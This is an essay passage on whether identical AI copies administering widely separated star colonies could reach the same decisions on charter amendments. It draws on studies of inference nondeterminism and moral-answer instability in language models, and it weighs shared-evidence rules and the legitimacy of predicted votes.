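Engineers can make an AI repeat its answers exactly, but they have to design for it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore how it rounded them. With software that prevented this, all 1,000 answers matched.

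Learning undermines the first premise, because a copy that has governed a colony for five thousand years no longer reasons exactly as it did at launch. Each site could keep an untouched founding version and use it only for amendments. It could also carry frozen simulations of the other sites' copies to predict their votes. But the founding version may misunderstand evidence nobody imagined when it left, and a frozen simulation describes a distant copy as it used to be. If every copy stopped changing, the simulations would stay accurate and the copies could agree at any distance, but they would give up the learning that makes amendments worthwhile. A flaw in the founding version would also lead every site to the same mistake, as with correlated errors in a majority check.

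The second premise fails because copies in different places have different evidence. One copy may run a million simple digital minds and find that they accept large losses to avoid damage. Another may have no such minds and know only a persuasive argument that this behaviour proves nothing. Both can follow the procedure perfectly and get different answers.

Evidence also arrives in a different order at each site. Suppose an experiment in the far east suggests that these minds suffer, and in the same year a site in the far west publishes a refutation of an earlier, similar experiment. For up to 2,000 years, eastern sites know only about the new experiment and western sites know only about the refutation. An ideal reasoner with both reports would reach the same belief whichever came first. But if the amendment date falls before both reports reach both regions, the regions will decide on different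 evidence.

The third premise may fail when a judgment is close, because a small difference can change the result. Suppose each copy's score differs from the average by a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The table shows how many of a million sites would fall on the opposite side of the threshold from the average.

| Distance of the average score from the threshold | Sites that decide differently |
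|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| σ | 159,000 |
| 2σ | 23,000 |
| 3σ | 1,350 |
| 5σ | 0.3 on average |

Even in the last row, there is about a one in four chance that at least one site decides differently. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because the copies would then disagree about cases near the new threshold.

Present-day language models also give less stable answers when a moral question has no clear answer. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues tested 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Most chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, and some gave answers that depended on the wording. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question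 could reverse a model's advice. People did not show this bias, which probably came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Those models were far weaker than an AI that could run a star system, and founders can set the wording of any question they foresee. The results are more worrying for questions nobody foresaw, because each copy would have to word those itself.

### Doubts about the others

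A predicted vote can also go wrong if a copy's best choice depends on what the others will do. For example, sites that adopt a limit on probe speed lose territory to any that don't. Hofstadter describes a similar game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems obviously right until a player realizes that somebody might waver. That thought makes the player waver too, and the others are presumably thinking the same. Hofstadter calls this *reverberant doubt* and notes that clever players may fall into it faster.

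The danger grows with the number of players. If each of the other nineteen refrains independently with probability q, refraining pays 1,000 × q¹⁹ dollars on average. Pushing becomes the better choice once a player thinks each of the others has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing. With a million players and the same payoffs, a chance of about 1 in 430,000 is enough. Identical copies would have less reason than strangers to doubt each other, but a copy could hardly rule out drift at other sites with that much confidence.

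*Emergence of Empires in the Terragen Sphere*, a fictional history from the shared setting Orion's Arm, describes a government that relies on such predictions. The First Federation governs star systems so far apart that signals take decades to travel between them. It relies on standardised AIs called FedReps, which are so alike that each can generally deduce what the others would do. The federation still fails to hold together between the stars. It later centralises, becomes less efficient and collapses, and smaller powers replace it. The story is not evidence, since it is invented, and it does not attribute the failure to the FedReps' predictions. It does suggest that administrators who agree with one another could plausibly still govern populations that grow apart.

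### Agreeing by leaving evidence out

One response to the problem of local evidence is to have the copies consider only facts that every site is sure to have, but each kind of shared fact leaves something out.

| Permitted input | When every site can have it | What the copies must ignore |
|---|---|---|
| An archive sealed at launch | From the start | Everything learned since |
| Experiments that any site can repeat | On the date set for the test | Local history and unrepeatable events |
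| Events visible in the sky | Up to 2,000 years after the first site sees them | Anything telescopes cannot show |
| Findings that sites send to all the others | Up to 2,000 years after sending | Findings still on their way |

Admitting findings from other sites lets the copies go on learning, and it is faster than a vote. Suppose a site at the edge sends out its evidence about simple digital minds in year 0. Every copy has the evidence by year 2,000, when they all run the procedure. A majority poll from the same site would take 4,457 years, including the time for news of the result to spread. From the centre, the procedure would take 1,000 years and the poll 2,587. The procedure takes less than half as long in both cases because no copy has to send a ballot back.

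This works only if every site receives the same findings, since one lost message could cause a split, as it could in a reconciliation. A hostile site could also send only the results that favour its side. Accepting only repeatable experiments would make such selective reporting easier to detect, but it would exclude much of what a colony learns from experience.

The copies reach agreement by ignoring what only some of them know. A copy with proof that the digital minds at its site suffer would have to leave them unprotected for up to 2,000 years while the proof travelled, and under a sealed archive it could never use the proof. The delay is especially hard to justify if those minds exist at no other site, since nobody elsewhere needs to change anything. A charter could let copies act on private evidence when the change affects only their own colonies, but their rules would then differ again.

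### Whether predicted consent is consent

Suppose a copy predicts that 62 per cent of the sites would approve the amendment, and a real poll would have given the same result. The sites get what they would have chosen, perhaps thousands of years sooner. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient relies on a similar judgment about what the patient would want.

But the surgeon acts this way only because the patient cannot answer in time, and the patient can refuse further treatment on waking. Voting also lets people bargain, change their minds after a debate, or refuse for reasons they have told nobody, which a forecast of their choice does not, even if it is correct. The forecast also leaves out settlers born since the last news arrived.

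Yudkowsky gives a related warning about everyday life. He thinks a helpful person should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere for others' good. He also thinks no one should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's true wishes while that person protests. He adds that different precautions apply to AI. A copy might predict far better than a politician, but if the inhabitants suspected an error, they would have no ballots to count. Of the four tests of a legitimate amendment, predicted votes do badly on who had a say and on whether a site can verify the result.

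A prediction is easier to defend as a stopgap. The copies could adopt the predicted result while they collect real ballots, then keep or reverse the change when the count arrives. If they predicted a vote to protect simple digital minds, for example, colonies could be barred from deleting them until then. If that prediction proved wrong, the colonies would have lost the use of some computers for a few thousand years, whereas deletions allowed by a wrong prediction could not be reversed.

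### Discoveries nobody foresaw

Suppose the founders thought only about suffering, and a copy at one site later concludes that killing a mind painlessly is wrong. No trigger clause covers the case. The copy could try to predict a vote, but copies elsewhere have not heard the argument, so it would have to predict what they would think after considering it. Once the argument was in every archive, each copy could use a common procedure to assess it, if the founders had made the procedure general enough. The founders would then be accepting in advance conclusions they could not foresee.

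In principle, an updateless policy has a response to every possible observation, but no founder could write them all out. A comment below *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that an AI could instead work out which responses its creator would have chosen with enough time and computing power. Those responses would still depend on the creator's preferences and prior beliefs. If the founders were certain that a painless death harms nobody, a copy following a policy based on their beliefs would treat every later argument to the contrary as mistaken.

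Stating a clause's purpose can correct some errors of this kind. Founders who believe that sacrifices bring rain could require whatever keeps their society alive, and their descendants could abandon the sacrifices after learning how weather works. This would not help if the founders valued sacrifice for its own sake. The dispute over painless killing may be closer to this case, since two colonies could know all the same facts and still disagree. A rule that each copy applies alone could give both the same answer only by favouring the founders' view or using the method they chose for settling such disagreements.
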